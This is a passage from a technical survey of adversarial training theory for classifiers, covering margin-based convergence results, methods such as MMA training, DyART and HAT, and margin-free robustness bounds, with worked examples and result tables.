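For comparison, Charles and colleagues consider standard training on a single example, x = (1, 0) with label +1. The weights start at (0, c), at a right angle to the best direction, and the step size is 1. The second coordinate of the gradient is always zero, so after t steps the weights are (a, c) for some a. Each step adds 1/(1 + eᵃ) to a, so a stays just below ln(t + 1).

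The margin is a/√(a² + c²). It reaches ε when a = cε/√(1 − ε²), and the number of steps this takes is about

exp( cε/√(1 − ε²) )

The theorem that Charles and colleagues state has exp(c/(1 − ε)) instead. Their proof replaces ε/√(1 − ε²) by 1/(1 − ε) as a lower bound, although 1/(1 − ε) is the larger number. The difference is big for c = 10:

| Target margin | Steps, direct calculation | Steps, printed formula |
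|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 320 | about 485 million |
| 0.9 | about 930 million | about 10⁴³ |

Their main conclusion holds in a weaker form. As ε approaches the best margin, which is 1 here, the exponent grows like c/√(2(1 − ε)), so the time is still exponential.

The delay comes from the starting weights. Standard training never reduces the unhelpful weight c, so a has to outgrow it, and a grows only logarithmically. Adversarial training subtracts a multiple of w at every step, which shrinks c. With the same start at c = 10, the same step size and a budget of 0.5, adversarial training reaches a margin of 0.5 in six steps. Standard training started at zero would find the best direction in its first step, so this example does not show that standard training is always slower.

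### Choosing the budget

A classifier with a margin of at least ε may not have the largest possible margin. *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2019) shows that, for Euclidean attacks with a budget below γ, continued adversarial training converges to the same max-margin direction as standard training. If one chooses the budget to suit the number of steps T, the distance from that direction shrinks roughly like 1/√T, compared with 1/log T for standard training.

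The perceptron bound gives an intuition for the faster rate. Any classifier that withstands a budget of 0.99γ has a margin within 1% of the best. Raising the budget towards γ guarantees a margin closer to the best but requires more updates. Solving the bound for the budget shows that T updates are enough to bring the margin within about (1 + γ)/√T of the best.

Choosing such a budget requires knowing γ approximately. If the budget exceeds the best margin in the attacker's norm, no classifier withstands the attack on every example. Li and colleagues proved that the robust loss then has a single minimum at finite weights, so the weights stop growing during training. In this case, training is equivalent to minimising the ordinary loss plus a penalty proportional to ‖w‖∗.

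### Two examples with two different limits

For attacks in other norms, Li and colleagues proved that gradient descent converges to the direction with the largest robust margin. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) uses a small dataset to show how this direction can differ from the limit of standard training. The dataset has two points, (½, ¼) and (½, ½), both with label +1, and the attacker can change each coordinate by up to ¼.

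When both examples have the same label and the classifier has no shift, the max-margin direction points from the origin to the nearest point on the line segment between them. Here that point is (½, ¼), so standard training tends towards the direction (2, 1)/√5. An attack on a classifier with positive weights moves the examples to (¼, 0) and (¼, ¼). The nearest point to the origin is now (¼, 0), so adversarial training tends towards (1, 0).

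The classifier (2, 1)/√5 gives the first example a score of 1.25/√5 and has an ℓ₁ norm of 3/√5, so the smallest per-coordinate distance is 1.25/3, or 0.417. For the classifier (1, 0), this distance is 0.5, the largest value possible on these data. The same calculation gives the limits for smaller budgets.

| Budget in training | Limiting direction | Smallest Euclidean distance | Smallest per-coordinate distance |
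|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard training) | (0.89, 0.45) | 0.559 | 0.417 |
| 0.1 | (0.94, 0.35) | 0.556 | 0.432 |
| 0.2 | (0.99, 0.16) | 0.534 | 0.464 |
| 0.25 | (1, 0) | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Adversarial training produces a smaller Euclidean margin than standard training but a larger margin in the attacker's norm. With a perturbation budget of ¼, the robust margin is 0.224 for the limit of standard training and 0.25 for the limit of adversarial training.

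Li and colleagues' theorem for such attacks requires step sizes that shrink exponentially with √d, which nobody uses in practice. Feng and Paudice removed this restriction. They proved that adversarial training with any constant step size converges to the direction with the largest robust margin if the data are robustly separable, meaning that some linear classifier withstands the attack on every training example. After t steps, the gap is at most of order ln ln t/ln t, which improves on the earlier bound of 1/√(ln t).

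The two-example dataset shows that this rate is the best possible in general. The weight on the first coordinate grows like 4 ln t and the weight on the second like 4 ln ln t. The attacked second example, (¼, ¼), adds less and less to the second weight but never stops. Judging by these leading terms, the second weight is still about 19% of the first after a million steps and 12% after 10¹² steps.

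### No uniform speed for per-coordinate attacks

Convergence in the limit does not guarantee useful progress within a given number of steps. For any budget ε between 0 and 2 and any number of steps T above 64/ε, Feng and Paudice constructed a robustly separable dataset on which the loss after T steps of adversarial training, with any step size, is still above a constant that depends only on ε. If training continues forever, the loss also keeps rising again from time to time.

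The dataset is a single example with one coordinate equal to 2 and a very large number of tiny coordinates, all smaller than the attack budget ε. An attacker can reverse the sign of each tiny coordinate, so the best classifier gives them zero weight. But gradient steps overshoot zero, and these weights keep switching between positive and negative. Each weight is small, but together they make ‖w‖₁ large, and the attack lowers the score by ε‖w‖₁.

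The construction requires very high dimensions, with 1.6 billion coordinates for T = 100. For any one dataset, the loss does tend to zero. But the bound that Charles and colleagues proved for Euclidean attacks depends only on the margin, the budget and the number of examples, and no such bound can hold for per-coordinate attacks. The Euclidean norm has a kink only at w = 0, which training leaves in its first step, while ‖w‖₁ has a kink wherever any weight is zero, which is where the best classifier often lies.

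Feng and Paudice studied how adversarial training affects the sharpness of the loss, which is its largest curvature as the weights change. They measured it in four kinds of deep network trained on CIFAR-10. Under standard training with step size η, sharpness usually rises to about 2/η and stays near it. Under adversarial training, it rose at first and then tended to fall. Random perturbations of the training data did not have this effect. Feng and Paudice also proved that, in a simplified model with one input and two parameters, attacks during training lead to a much lower final sharpness. They did not prove a theorem about margin for deep networks, and their results do not determine how far the decision boundary is from the data.

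### When the optimiser and the attacker use different norms

The robust margin contains two norms. The attacker determines the one in the numerator, and the optimiser determines the one in the denominator. Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024), in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, proved this for steepest descent, the family that includes gradient descent and coordinate descent, in the limit of small steps. If some linear classifier withstands the attack on every training example, training with a method whose norm is ‖·‖ₐ maximises

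min over training examples of [ y(w·x) − ε‖w‖∗ ] / ‖w‖ₐ

Equivalently, training finds the w that minimises ‖w‖ₐ + λ‖w‖∗ while giving every unperturbed example an output margin of at least 1. The weight λ grows with the attack budget, so a stronger attack puts more emphasis on the attacker's norm, ‖w‖∗. At the largest budget that any classifier can withstand, all the methods reach the same solutions.

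Below that budget, a mismatch between the norms can still increase robust test error. Suppose the attacker has a per-coordinate budget ε, and the true classifier and each input have only k nonzero coordinates out of d. Tsilivis and colleagues compare upper bounds on robust test error for coordinate descent, which tends to find solutions with a small ‖w‖₁, and gradient descent, which tends to find solutions with a small ‖w‖₂. The two bounds are similar without an attack, but an attack adds a term proportional to εk for coordinate descent and one proportional to ε√(kd) for gradient descent. For k = 4 and d = 10,000, εk is 4ε and ε√(kd) is 200ε.

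Matching the attacker's norm is not always best. If the true classifier uses all coordinates but each input has only a few non-zero ones, the bound for gradient descent is lower even under attack. These comparisons can mislead because they are between upper bounds. When the inputs have no zero coordinates and the true classifier uses all of them, the bounds predict similar results under attack, but in simulations with few training examples, the methods' robust generalisation gaps differed by more than 20 percentage points, and gradient descent did worse.

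The architecture matters too. Tsilivis and colleagues replaced each weight of the linear classifier with a difference of two squares, u₊² − u₋². The resulting network can represent exactly the same classifiers, but if the robust loss tends to zero, gradient descent on u₊ and u₋ leads to a KKT point of a problem that favours a small ‖w‖₁. In the simulations, this network did about as well as coordinate descent.

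In one study of nonlinear networks, researchers could test the effect of the optimiser but not predict it. They trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer to tell 2s from 7s in MNIST, under attacks that could change each pixel by up to 0.2. Gradient descent and sign descent both reached 100% robust accuracy on the training set, but on test images sign descent's robust accuracy was 4.11 percentage points higher, averaged over three runs. Without attacks, the choice of optimiser made little difference. In convolutional networks, gradient descent did better.

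### What the theorem for deep networks proves

Lyu and Zhu (2022) proved the main theorem on margin in adversarially trained deep networks, in *Implicit bias of adversarial training for deep neural networks*. They first considered deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several weight matrices in a row. They proved that, on linearly separable data, adversarial training with gradient descent makes the product of these matrices converge in direction to the max-margin direction of the original data. This agrees with the linear result for Euclidean attacks. For per-coordinate attacks, the two-example dataset gives a different limit even with a single layer.

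Their second result covers nonlinear homogeneous networks and does not require linearly separable data. Let δ be the perturbation that the attack finds for a training example at the current weights θ. The relevant margin is the weight-normalised margin on the attacked inputs:

adversarial weight-normalised margin = min over training examples of y·f(θ; x + δ) / ‖θ‖₂^L

As Tsilivis and colleagues restate the theorem, it assumes gradient flow on the exponential loss, an attack whose perturbation does not change when all the weights grow by the same factor, and a loss under attack that tends to zero. The weights then converge in direction to a KKT point of the problem

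minimise ½‖θ‖₂² subject to y·f(θ; x + δ) ≥ 1 for every training example and every allowed δ

The condition on the attack keeps the problem homogeneous. If all weights grow by a factor of c, the gradient of the score with respect to the input grows by a factor of c^L, but its direction and the signs of its entries stay the same. The fast gradient sign method uses only the signs, so it finds the same perturbation, and the score on the attacked input grows by a factor of c^L. The attacked inputs can therefore replace the original ones in the theory that Lyu and Li developed for standard training. Lyu and Zhu also cover projected gradient descent and the fast gradient method, which steps along the gradient itself.

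The perturbation changes as the weights change. If the attack finds the exact worst case, this change has no first-order effect on the score, by Danskin's theorem. This is not guaranteed if the attack is approximate.

Lyu and Zhu continued this work in *Analyzing the implicit bias of adversarial training from a generalized margin perspective* (2025). Feng and Paudice count it among the studies that extend the linear results to other linear networks and training dynamics. They note that it assumes robustly separable data and small step sizes.

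### What the limit guarantees

Most of the robustness follows from the assumption that the loss tends to zero. If it does so under an exact attack, every training example ends up further than ε from the decision boundary, whichever KKT point the weights approach. If training uses an approximate attack such as projected gradient descent, a vanishing loss shows only that the perturbations found by that attack don't cause misclassification.

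The theorem adds a preference among the networks that withstand the attack, but this preference need not favour larger distances. The table shows this for the dataset of 10,000 orthogonal examples of length 100, half in each class. It compares the network that has one hidden unit per example and negative shifts with the one that has a single unit per class.

| Network | Distance to the boundary | Margin without attack | Margin at budget 0.5 | Margin at budget 2 |
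|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit per example | at least 50 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |
| One unit per class | 1 | 0.35 | 0.18 | attack succeeds |

At a budget of 0.5, both networks withstand the attack, and the less robust one has by far the larger adversarial weight-normalised margin. At a budget of 2, the attack succeeds against the less robust network, which eliminates it from the comparison. The budget therefore sets a minimum distance to the decision boundary. Beyond that minimum, the margin that training enlarges does not reliably indicate the distance. Some methods, such as max-margin adversarial (MMA) training, address this by adjusting the budget for each example.

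In Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir's setting with 3,332 orthogonal examples, a single perturbation of length about 8.7 fools every network at a KKT point of the standard problem. A network that withstands a Euclidean budget of 9 cannot have this weakness of standard training, and the hand-built network shows that such networks exist. But no theorem guarantees that adversarial training will find one.

The guarantee is also limited to convergence to a KKT point. Vardi and colleagues proved that in standard training, such a point might not even be a local optimum. Standard training is adversarial training with a perturbation budget of zero, so their counterexamples also rule out a general guarantee of optimality for adversarial training.

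### Where the linear proof breaks down

The linear results rest on four facts, and each of them fails or becomes an assumption for a deep network.

The formula for the robust margin depends on the worst perturbation reducing every example's margin by the same amount, ε‖w‖∗. Tsilivis and colleagues point out that this fails even for a linear classifier applied to fixed nonlinear features of the input. Take the features (x, x²) and the weights (0, 1), which give the score x². With a budget of 0.5, an attacker can lower the score by 0.75 at x = 1 and by 2.75 at x = 3. No single term can therefore replace ε‖w‖∗, and it is unclear how to compute the right margin without further assumptions about the features. This model's robust loss is still convex because the model is linear in its weights, which a deep network is not.

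The perceptron proof also requires every update to make progress towards the best classifier w\*. This holds because the gradient of a linear score with respect to the weights is the input, whatever the current weights are. In a deep network, the gradient for one layer depends on the weights of the others, so an update that improves the current network may move it away from the best one. Lyu and Li instead compare each update with the current weights, which is enough to show that the margin keeps rising, but not that it reaches its maximum.

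For linear classifiers, adversarial training drives the loss to zero if the best achievable margin exceeds the perturbation budget, because the loss is convex. For deep networks, gradient descent may not find a robust network even if one exists, so Lyu and Zhu have to assume in their theorem that it does.

Finally, a linear score divided by ‖w‖∗ is a distance, but a network's score divided by ‖θ‖₂^L is not.

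### The theorem that a better margin would allow

An adequate margin M for deep networks would make it possible to prove a theorem of roughly this form:

*Suppose some choice of weights gives every training example a margin M of at least γ, and train with a budget ε below γ. After a number of steps that is polynomial in n and 1/(γ − ε), every training example has a margin M of at least ε. The distance from each example to the boundary is then at least M/K, for a known and moderate constant K, and the share of new inputs that an attacker can fool is below a bound that shrinks as M and n grow.*

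The attack would also have to be computable in reasonable time. For linear classifiers and Euclidean attacks, M is the distance itself and K is 1. Charles and colleagues proved the part about training, and the part about new inputs follows from margin bounds on test error.

For deep networks, each candidate meets only some of the conditions. The input-space margin satisfies the condition on distance by definition, but nobody has proved that adversarial training makes it large within a known time. There is a theorem about training for the adversarial weight-normalised margin, but it gives no time limit, no guarantee that the margin reaches its maximum, and no constant K for converting the margin into distance. The adversarial all-layer margin appears in a bound on robust test error, and the Lipschitz constant of the first layer converts it into a lower bound on distance, but nobody has proved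 that adversarial training increases it.

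## Training methods that enlarge the distance to the boundary

Several groups have tried to enlarge the distance to the boundary directly, without a theorem to guide them. They use an attack to estimate each training example's distance, then change the weights to increase it. Their measurements also show which examples ordinary adversarial training helps and which it leaves close to the boundary.

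### Raising a distance that has no formula

Increasing the distance to the boundary by gradient descent requires the gradient of that distance with respect to the weights. Danskin's theorem gives the equivalent gradient for adversarial training, where the set of perturbations allowed to the attacker is fixed. It does not apply here, because the set of perturbations that fool the network changes with the weights. In *MMA Training*, Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) solved this problem by computing the gradient at the nearest boundary point instead of at the input.

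Call that point x̂. The correct class ties with a rival there, so the output margin m(x̂) is zero. If a small change in the weights makes m(x̂) positive, the network now classifies x̂ correctly, and the boundary has moved away from x. How far it has moved depends on how steeply the output margin falls near x̂:

change in d(x) ≈ change in m(x̂) / ‖∇m(x̂)‖∗

Here ∇m is the gradient of m with respect to the input. Unlike the linearised distance, this formula uses the gradient at the boundary, so it becomes exact as the change in the weights shrinks.

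For the linear classifier w = (3, 4) and the input x = (2, 1), the distance is 2 and the nearest boundary point is (0.8, −0.6). At that point, the gradient of the score with respect to w is the point itself. Adding it to w gives (3.8, 3.4) and increases the distance to 11/√26, or about 2.16. This step is perpendicular to w, so to first order it rotates the boundary without lengthening w. The step is also perpendicular to the weights in a homogeneous network of order L, because the dot product of the gradient and the weights is L times the score, which is zero on the boundary.

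Ding and colleagues derived the gradient of the distance to the boundary for smooth scores and norms. Their printed formula lacks a minus sign, but this does not affect the algorithm. For ReLU networks they proved only that, if the shortest successful perturbation is unique, the distance grows when the loss at that perturbation falls.

### A separate budget for each example

Max-margin adversarial (MMA) training aims to increase the average distance, but only up to a cap d_max. Its objective is to minimise

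Σ max(0, d_max − d(x)) + β · (ordinary loss on misclassified examples)

where the sum runs over the correctly classified examples and β sets the balance between the two parts. For each batch, the algorithm works as follows:

1. It separates the misclassified examples and applies the ordinary loss to them.
2. It attacks every other example by projected gradient descent, with a budget equal to that example's estimated distance from the previous pass over the data.
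3. It searches along the line through the perturbation for the point where the prediction changes, further out if the attack failed and closer in if it succeeded. The distance to this point is the new estimate.
4. If the estimate is below d_max, it adds the perturbed example to the batch.
5. It updates the weights to lower the cross-entropy loss, giving the perturbed examples a weight of 2/3 and their originals a weight of 1/3.

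Training includes the original inputs because, without them, the loss became so flat around the inputs that the attack had trouble finding short perturbations. Direct attacks also missed some successful perturbations in testing. One CIFAR-10 network, trained without the originals and with perturbations capped at 32/255 per pixel value, kept 53.7% accuracy against direct attacks with a budget of 8/255, but only 46.3% when Ding and colleagues added perturbations made for other networks. Including the originals in training reduced this gap from 7.4 to 3.0 percentage points.

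### When a fixed budget shrinks the margin

Standard adversarial training lowers the loss at a fixed budget ε, which may differ from an example's current distance to the boundary. Ding and colleagues proved that if ε equals this distance, an update that lowers the loss cannot shrink the distance. If ε is smaller, the update raises a lower bound on the distance, and if ε is larger, it raises only an upper bound.

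The table illustrates this with an input that an attacker can move in one direction by an amount s. Each row gives the output margin as a function of s.

| Output margin | At s = 0.5 | At s = 1 | At s = 2 | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update: 1 − s | 0.5 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Update A: 1.35 − 1.5s | 0.6 | −0.15 | −1.65 | 0.9 |
| Update B: 0.4 − 0.5s | 0.15 | −0.1 | −0.6 | 0.8 |

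Update A lowers the loss in training with a budget of 0.5, and update B lowers it with a budget of 2, but both updates bring the boundary closer. With a budget of 1, which equals the current distance to the boundary, both updates raise the loss.

Ding and colleagues tracked 500 CIFAR-10 images during training, using a 1,000-step attack to estimate each image's Euclidean distance to the decision boundary. Adversarial training with a fixed budget of 2.5 raised some distances above 2.5 but left other images near the boundary throughout. At the end of training, 37.8% of the images had distances below 0.05, compared with 20.4% after MMA training with a cap of 3.

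### Results on CIFAR-10 and MNIST

The next table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 when an attacker can change each pixel value by up to the stated amount. An image counts as robust only if it withstands all 320 attacks, most of them transferred from other networks. The "gradual" network trained against attacks whose size limit rose from zero to 24/255 over 50 passes. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training with separate loss terms for accuracy and robustness.

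| Training | Unperturbed | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget, 8/255 | 85.1% | 67.7% | 46.5% | 12.3% | 1.6% |
| Fixed budget, 16/255 | 68.9% | 58.0% | 46.1% | 22.7% | 7.0% |
| Fixed budget, 24/255 | 10.9% | 10.6% | 10.3% | 10.0% | 9.7% |
| Gradual, up to 24/255 | 58.4% | 49.1% | 41.1% | 23.8% | 9.7% |
| MMA, cap 12/255 | 88.6% | 68.0% | 43.4% | 11.5% | 1.4% |
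| MMA, cap 32/255 | 84.4% | 64.8% | 47.2% | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 71.0% | 52.9% | 18.2% | 3.6% |

With a fixed budget of 24/255, the network did little better than guessing among the ten classes. The gradual schedule avoided this failure, as the theorem suggests, because the budget starts out below most distances to the boundary. MMA training was much less sensitive to its cap than standard adversarial training was to its budget, but it did not beat TRADES at budgets up to 12/255.

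On MNIST, individual budgets gave no clear benefit against per-pixel attacks. A network trained with a gradual schedule up to 0.45 kept 87.3% accuracy at a budget of 0.4, and one trained with MMA kept 85.2%. Against Euclidean attacks, MMA with a cap of 6 reached an average distance to the boundary of 2.76 with 97.7% accuracy on unperturbed digits, while standard training with a budget of 4 reached 2.53 with 91.8%.

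### Differentiating through the attack

*Adversarial Margin Maximization Networks* (Yan, Guo and Zhang, 2019) obtains the gradient of the distance by differentiating through DeepFool. Each DeepFool step is a formula in the network's scores and slopes, so software can differentiate the length of the whole perturbation with respect to the weights. Because the slopes also depend on the weights, this requires second derivatives. The method makes each pass over the data 6 to 14 times slower than in ordinary training.

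Including the second derivatives made a small network more accurate on MNIST. Its test error was 0.90% with Yan and colleagues' full method, 1.46% when they held the slopes constant, as Elsayed and colleagues had done, and 1.79% after ordinary training.

Their main aim was accuracy on new data, and they tested networks on five image datasets. For a 56-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, the average test distance doubled from 0.16 to 0.32 and the error fell from 5.96% to 5.75%. For a 50-layer network on ImageNet, the distance rose from 0.82 to 1.74 and the error fell from 23.85% to 23.54%. The distances in both training and testing came from DeepFool, so some of the increase may have occurred only because DeepFool became worse at finding the boundary.

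### What one update does to the boundary

Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, extended the formula for the change in distance so that it covers the max norm, and used it to measure how fast the boundary moves relative to each example. They started from two partly trained CIFAR-10 networks, one with 85% accuracy and no robustness, and the other with 75% accuracy and 42% robust accuracy. For each network, they computed a single step of adversarial training with a budget of 8/255 and looked at the images in that batch.

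Among the correctly classified images less than 8/255 from the boundary, the step brought the boundary closer to 28.8% in the first network and 29.4% in the second, even though the network was training on these images at that moment. All examples share the same weights, so a change that moves the boundary away from one example can move it closer to another.

The experiment measures instantaneous speeds on one batch per network, not the outcome of a whole training run. The attack that located the boundary may also have found only a locally nearest point, in which case the speed is for that part of the boundary.

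Xu and colleagues designed a training method, DyART, to reduce the conflict. It adds a penalty of e^(−αd)/α for each distance d below a cutoff, so increasing a small distance lowers the total loss more than increasing a large one by the same amount. In the network without robustness, among images within 4/255 of the boundary, the share that lost distance fell from 29.2% to 15.3% with DyART. At the settings printed for CIFAR-10, α = 3 and a cutoff of 16/255, the preference for small distances is mild, since an image at the cutoff still gets 83% of the weight of an image on the boundary.

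DyART also weights examples differently from MMA training. DyART keeps the division by ‖∇m(x̂)‖∗, so an example gets more weight if the output margin is flat near its boundary point. MMA training drops this factor, so, as Xu and colleagues point out, it does not follow the true gradient of the average distance.

MMA and DyART both replace the highest rival score with a smooth approximation, which places the boundary slightly too close to the input. With ten classes, the correct class's score can still exceed the highest rival score by up to 2.2 at MMA's approximate boundary and by up to 0.44 at DyART's.

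### Standing against stronger attacks

Xu and colleagues compared these methods on CIFAR-10, using the same 28-layer architecture for every network. They tested the networks with AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of attacks that needs no tuning for each network. The comparison included two methods that give more weight to vulnerable examples but use a substitute for distance to the boundary. GAIRAT counts the attack steps needed to change the prediction, and MAIL uses the output margin.

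The last column is the average distance in units of 1/255, with each distance capped at 16/255. It is calculated here from the area under the robust-accuracy curve, drawn with straight lines between the tested budgets.

| Training | Unperturbed | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | Capped average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 85.7% | 71.2% | 53.2% | 16.1% | 8.3 |
| TRADES | 82.9% | 70.7% | 54.3% | 21.6% | 8.6 |
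| MMA | 83.2% | 64.4% | 44.0% | 13.8% | 7.3 |
| GAIRAT | 86.6% | 64.6% | 38.2% | 7.6% | 6.8 |
| MAIL with TRADES | 84.0% | 69.1% | 50.1% | 17.0% | 8.1 |
| DyART | 85.6% | 71.7% | 54.7% | 20.8% | 8.6 |

In the tests by Xu and colleagues, MMA training does worse than standard adversarial training at every budget, and even on the capped average, which is the kind of quantity MMA is meant to maximise. The same calculation for the tests by Ding and colleagues puts MMA slightly ahead, with 7.8 for MMA with a cap of 32/255 and 7.6 for standard training with a budget of 8/255. Stronger attacks may explain the reversal, but the two studies also used different network sizes and training schedules. Xu and colleagues chose each method's settings for the best result at 8/255, which may have disadvantaged MMA at larger budgets.

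DyART improves on standard training by 1.5 percentage points at 8/255 and on TRADES by only 0.4. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset, it reached 18.0% at the same perturbation size, compared with 16.5% for standard training. GAIRAT's poor results suggest that weighting examples by a bad substitute for distance can work worse than weighting them equally.

This comparison dates from 2023, and there seems to be no newer one that includes both MMA and DyART. The best robust accuracies have since come from adversarial training with far more data. DyART reached 63.9% at 8/255 with generated images added to its training set, while the best result that Brau and colleagues cite is 74%. Larger networks and datasets have thus raised robust accuracy much more than direct margin maximisation has, although the two approaches can be combined.

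MMA training and DyART also produced the two networks whose scores ranked inputs poorly by distance in the tests by Ngnawé and colleagues.

### Margins larger than necessary

A larger distance is not always an improvement. In *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022) found that adversarial training increases the margin unnecessarily along certain adversarial directions. They attribute some of the method's loss of accuracy to this increase. If the boundary moves too far from one class, it can cut into a region containing images of another class.

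*Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that as the training budget grows, excessive margins become more common, especially for examples near the boundary. This fits the results of Ding and colleagues, in which raising the fixed budget from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered accuracy on unperturbed images from 85.1% to 68.9% and barely changed robust accuracy at 8/255.

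Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli's remedy, helper-based adversarial training (HAT), adds deliberately mislabelled examples to TRADES. According to *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022), HAT finds an adversarial perturbation and doubles it to create a "helper" example. A second network, trained only on unperturbed images, labels the helper. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, HAT therefore trains the main network to predict the original class at 8/255 and a different class at 16/255 in the same direction, which tends to place the boundary between the two.

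Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli report a notable gain in accuracy without a loss of robustness. Hameed and Buesser (2022), in *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting*, found the same effect when they added helper examples to other methods. *Robust Alignment* (2026), which tries to reconcile accuracy with robustness, still cites the diagnosis.

### Choosing one number for the whole dataset

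These methods maximise different summaries of the distances, and the choice of summary can determine whether training helps. Yan and colleagues show this with two classes shaped as narrow vertical strips. One strip lies at x₁ = 1 and runs from x₂ = −2 to 4, and the other lies at x₁ = −1 and runs from x₂ = −4 to 2. A vertical boundary halfway between the strips separates the classes and is about 1 away from every point.

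If misclassified points are given negative distances, maximising the plain average distance tilts the boundary until it is perpendicular to the line between the class centres, (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The average rises to about 1.41, but one point in six ends up on the wrong side, because the distance gained by points far from the boundary outweighs the errors.

The same thing happened on MNIST, where maximising the plain average distance raised the test error from 1.79% to 2.26%, while counting only the smallest distances in each batch lowered it to 1.28%. When Yan and colleagues used an exponential loss that gives more weight to small distances, averaging over all examples gave an error of 0.94%, close to the 0.90% of the best minimum-based version. Some emphasis on points near the boundary is therefore useful, but a strict minimum isn't necessary.

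To compare networks by robustness, Ding and colleagues estimated Euclidean distances for 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images with Carlini and Wagner's attack.

| Training | Accuracy | Average distance | Lowest quarter, up to | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, no attacks | 95.1% | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Fixed budget, 0.5 | 89.2% | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.76 |
| Fixed budget, 1.0 | 83.8% | 1.01 | 0.30 | 0.91 |
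| Fixed budget, 2.5 | 65.2% | 1.19 | 0.00 | 0.88 |
| MMA, cap 3.0 | 81.2% | 1.09 | 0.21 | 0.92 |

The network with the largest average distance misclassifies more than a third of the images before any attack. The minimum distance would be no better for comparing these networks, because each misclassifies some images and so has a minimum of zero.

Capping the distance removes the reward for moving easy examples ever further from the boundary. MMA training, DyART and HAT all limit the useful distance in some way. If the cap equals the largest attack that matters, the capped average summarises robust accuracy over the relevant range of perturbation budgets. Methods with the same capped average can still differ. TRADES and DyART both score 8.6, but DyART is 2.6 percentage points more accurate on unperturbed images and TRADES is slightly more robust at 16/255.

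The right cap may also vary between images. Ding and colleagues note that some images are more ambiguous than others, and a perturbation that leaves a clear photograph recognisable may change what an ambiguous one shows.

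## Robustness theory that does without a margin

Many theorems about robustness do not use an input's distance from the decision boundary. Some apply to networks or kinds of attack that no margin-based theorem covers. What these theorems assume and what they leave unexplained show how much the lack of a suitable margin limits the theory.

### Learning with any set of perturbations

PAC (probably approximately correct) learning theory bounds the number of examples a learner needs to reach a given error on new data, whatever the distribution of the data. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) replaces the norm and the budget with a perturbation map, which gives, for each input, the set of altered inputs an attacker may substitute for it. This set can be a norm ball, all rotations of an image or any other set. A classifier makes a robust error on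 an example if it misclassifies any input in that example's set.

The complexity of the available classifiers enters through their VC dimension v, the largest number of inputs that they can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers with a shift, v is the number of coordinates plus one. If some available classifier makes no robust errors, then with probability at least 1 − p the learner achieves

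robust test error ≤ C · (v + ln(1/p))/n

where n is the number of examples and C is the same for every perturbation map. Even without an attacker, no learner can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor, so in this worst-case sense robustness requires no extra data. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, obtained the same rate slightly earlier by a different method.

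Hanneke and Shaeiri's learner trains many classifiers on random subsets of the data and lets them vote. Suppose an input has 100 allowed perturbations, and each of 100 classifiers is wrong on a different one. An attacker can fool any single classifier, but 99 of the 100 vote correctly at every perturbation. An idealised version of ordinary adversarial training instead picks the one available classifier with the fewest robust errors on the training set. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro showed in 2019 that this can fail even when v is 1, as can any other method that must output one of the available classifiers.

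The proof leaves out one training example at a time and counts how often the vote fails on the omitted example:

1. If the vote fails at some perturbation of the omitted example, at least half of the classifiers trained without that example are wrong there.
2. Every classifier trained with the example is right there, because it withstands all perturbations of its own training examples.
3. A classifier's errors therefore reveal which examples its training subset left out. If the vote fails for q examples, at least one subset in 16 produces a classifier with q/5 or more of these errors. But only a share 2^(−q/5) of all subsets leave out any given q/5 examples.
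4. Classifiers with VC dimension v cannot produce enough different patterns of errors to satisfy both conditions unless q is at most 60v.

The result gives no useful guarantee for current networks. The VC dimension of a ReLU network is at least of the order of its number of weights, so the bound for a million weights requires millions of examples. The learner must also fit a classifier to each subset with the exact minimum robust training error, which nobody can do for deep networks. Montasser proved that for some sets of classifiers, the number of these fits must be exponential in v, however much data is available.

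The theorem also doesn't explain why adversarial training of a single network works as well as it does. Hanneke and Shaeiri ask whether voting over adversarially trained networks could reduce robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on new data falls while robust training loss keeps decreasing.

### Adversarial Rademacher complexity

Other bounds depend on the size of the weights instead of their number. They use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of classifiers can fit random noise. Give each training example a random sign sᵢ, +1 or −1, and look for the classifier whose losses match the signs best. The adversarial version uses the loss under the worst allowed perturbation:

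R = E [ max over classifiers of (1/n) Σ sᵢ · (worst-case loss on example i) ]

For losses between 0 and 1, the robust test loss of every classifier in the set exceeds its robust training loss by at most 2R + 3√(ln(2/p)/(2n)), with probability at least 1 − p.

Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, determined this quantity for linear classifiers up to a constant factor. An attack of ε per coordinate adds a term of order εW√(d/n) if the weights have Euclidean length at most W, where d is the number of coordinates, and of order εW/√n if ‖w‖₁ is at most W. These terms differ by a factor of √d, which is about 55 for CIFAR-10 images. They also proved that R must contain a factor of √d under such attacks for deep networks with a limit on the product of their spectral norms.

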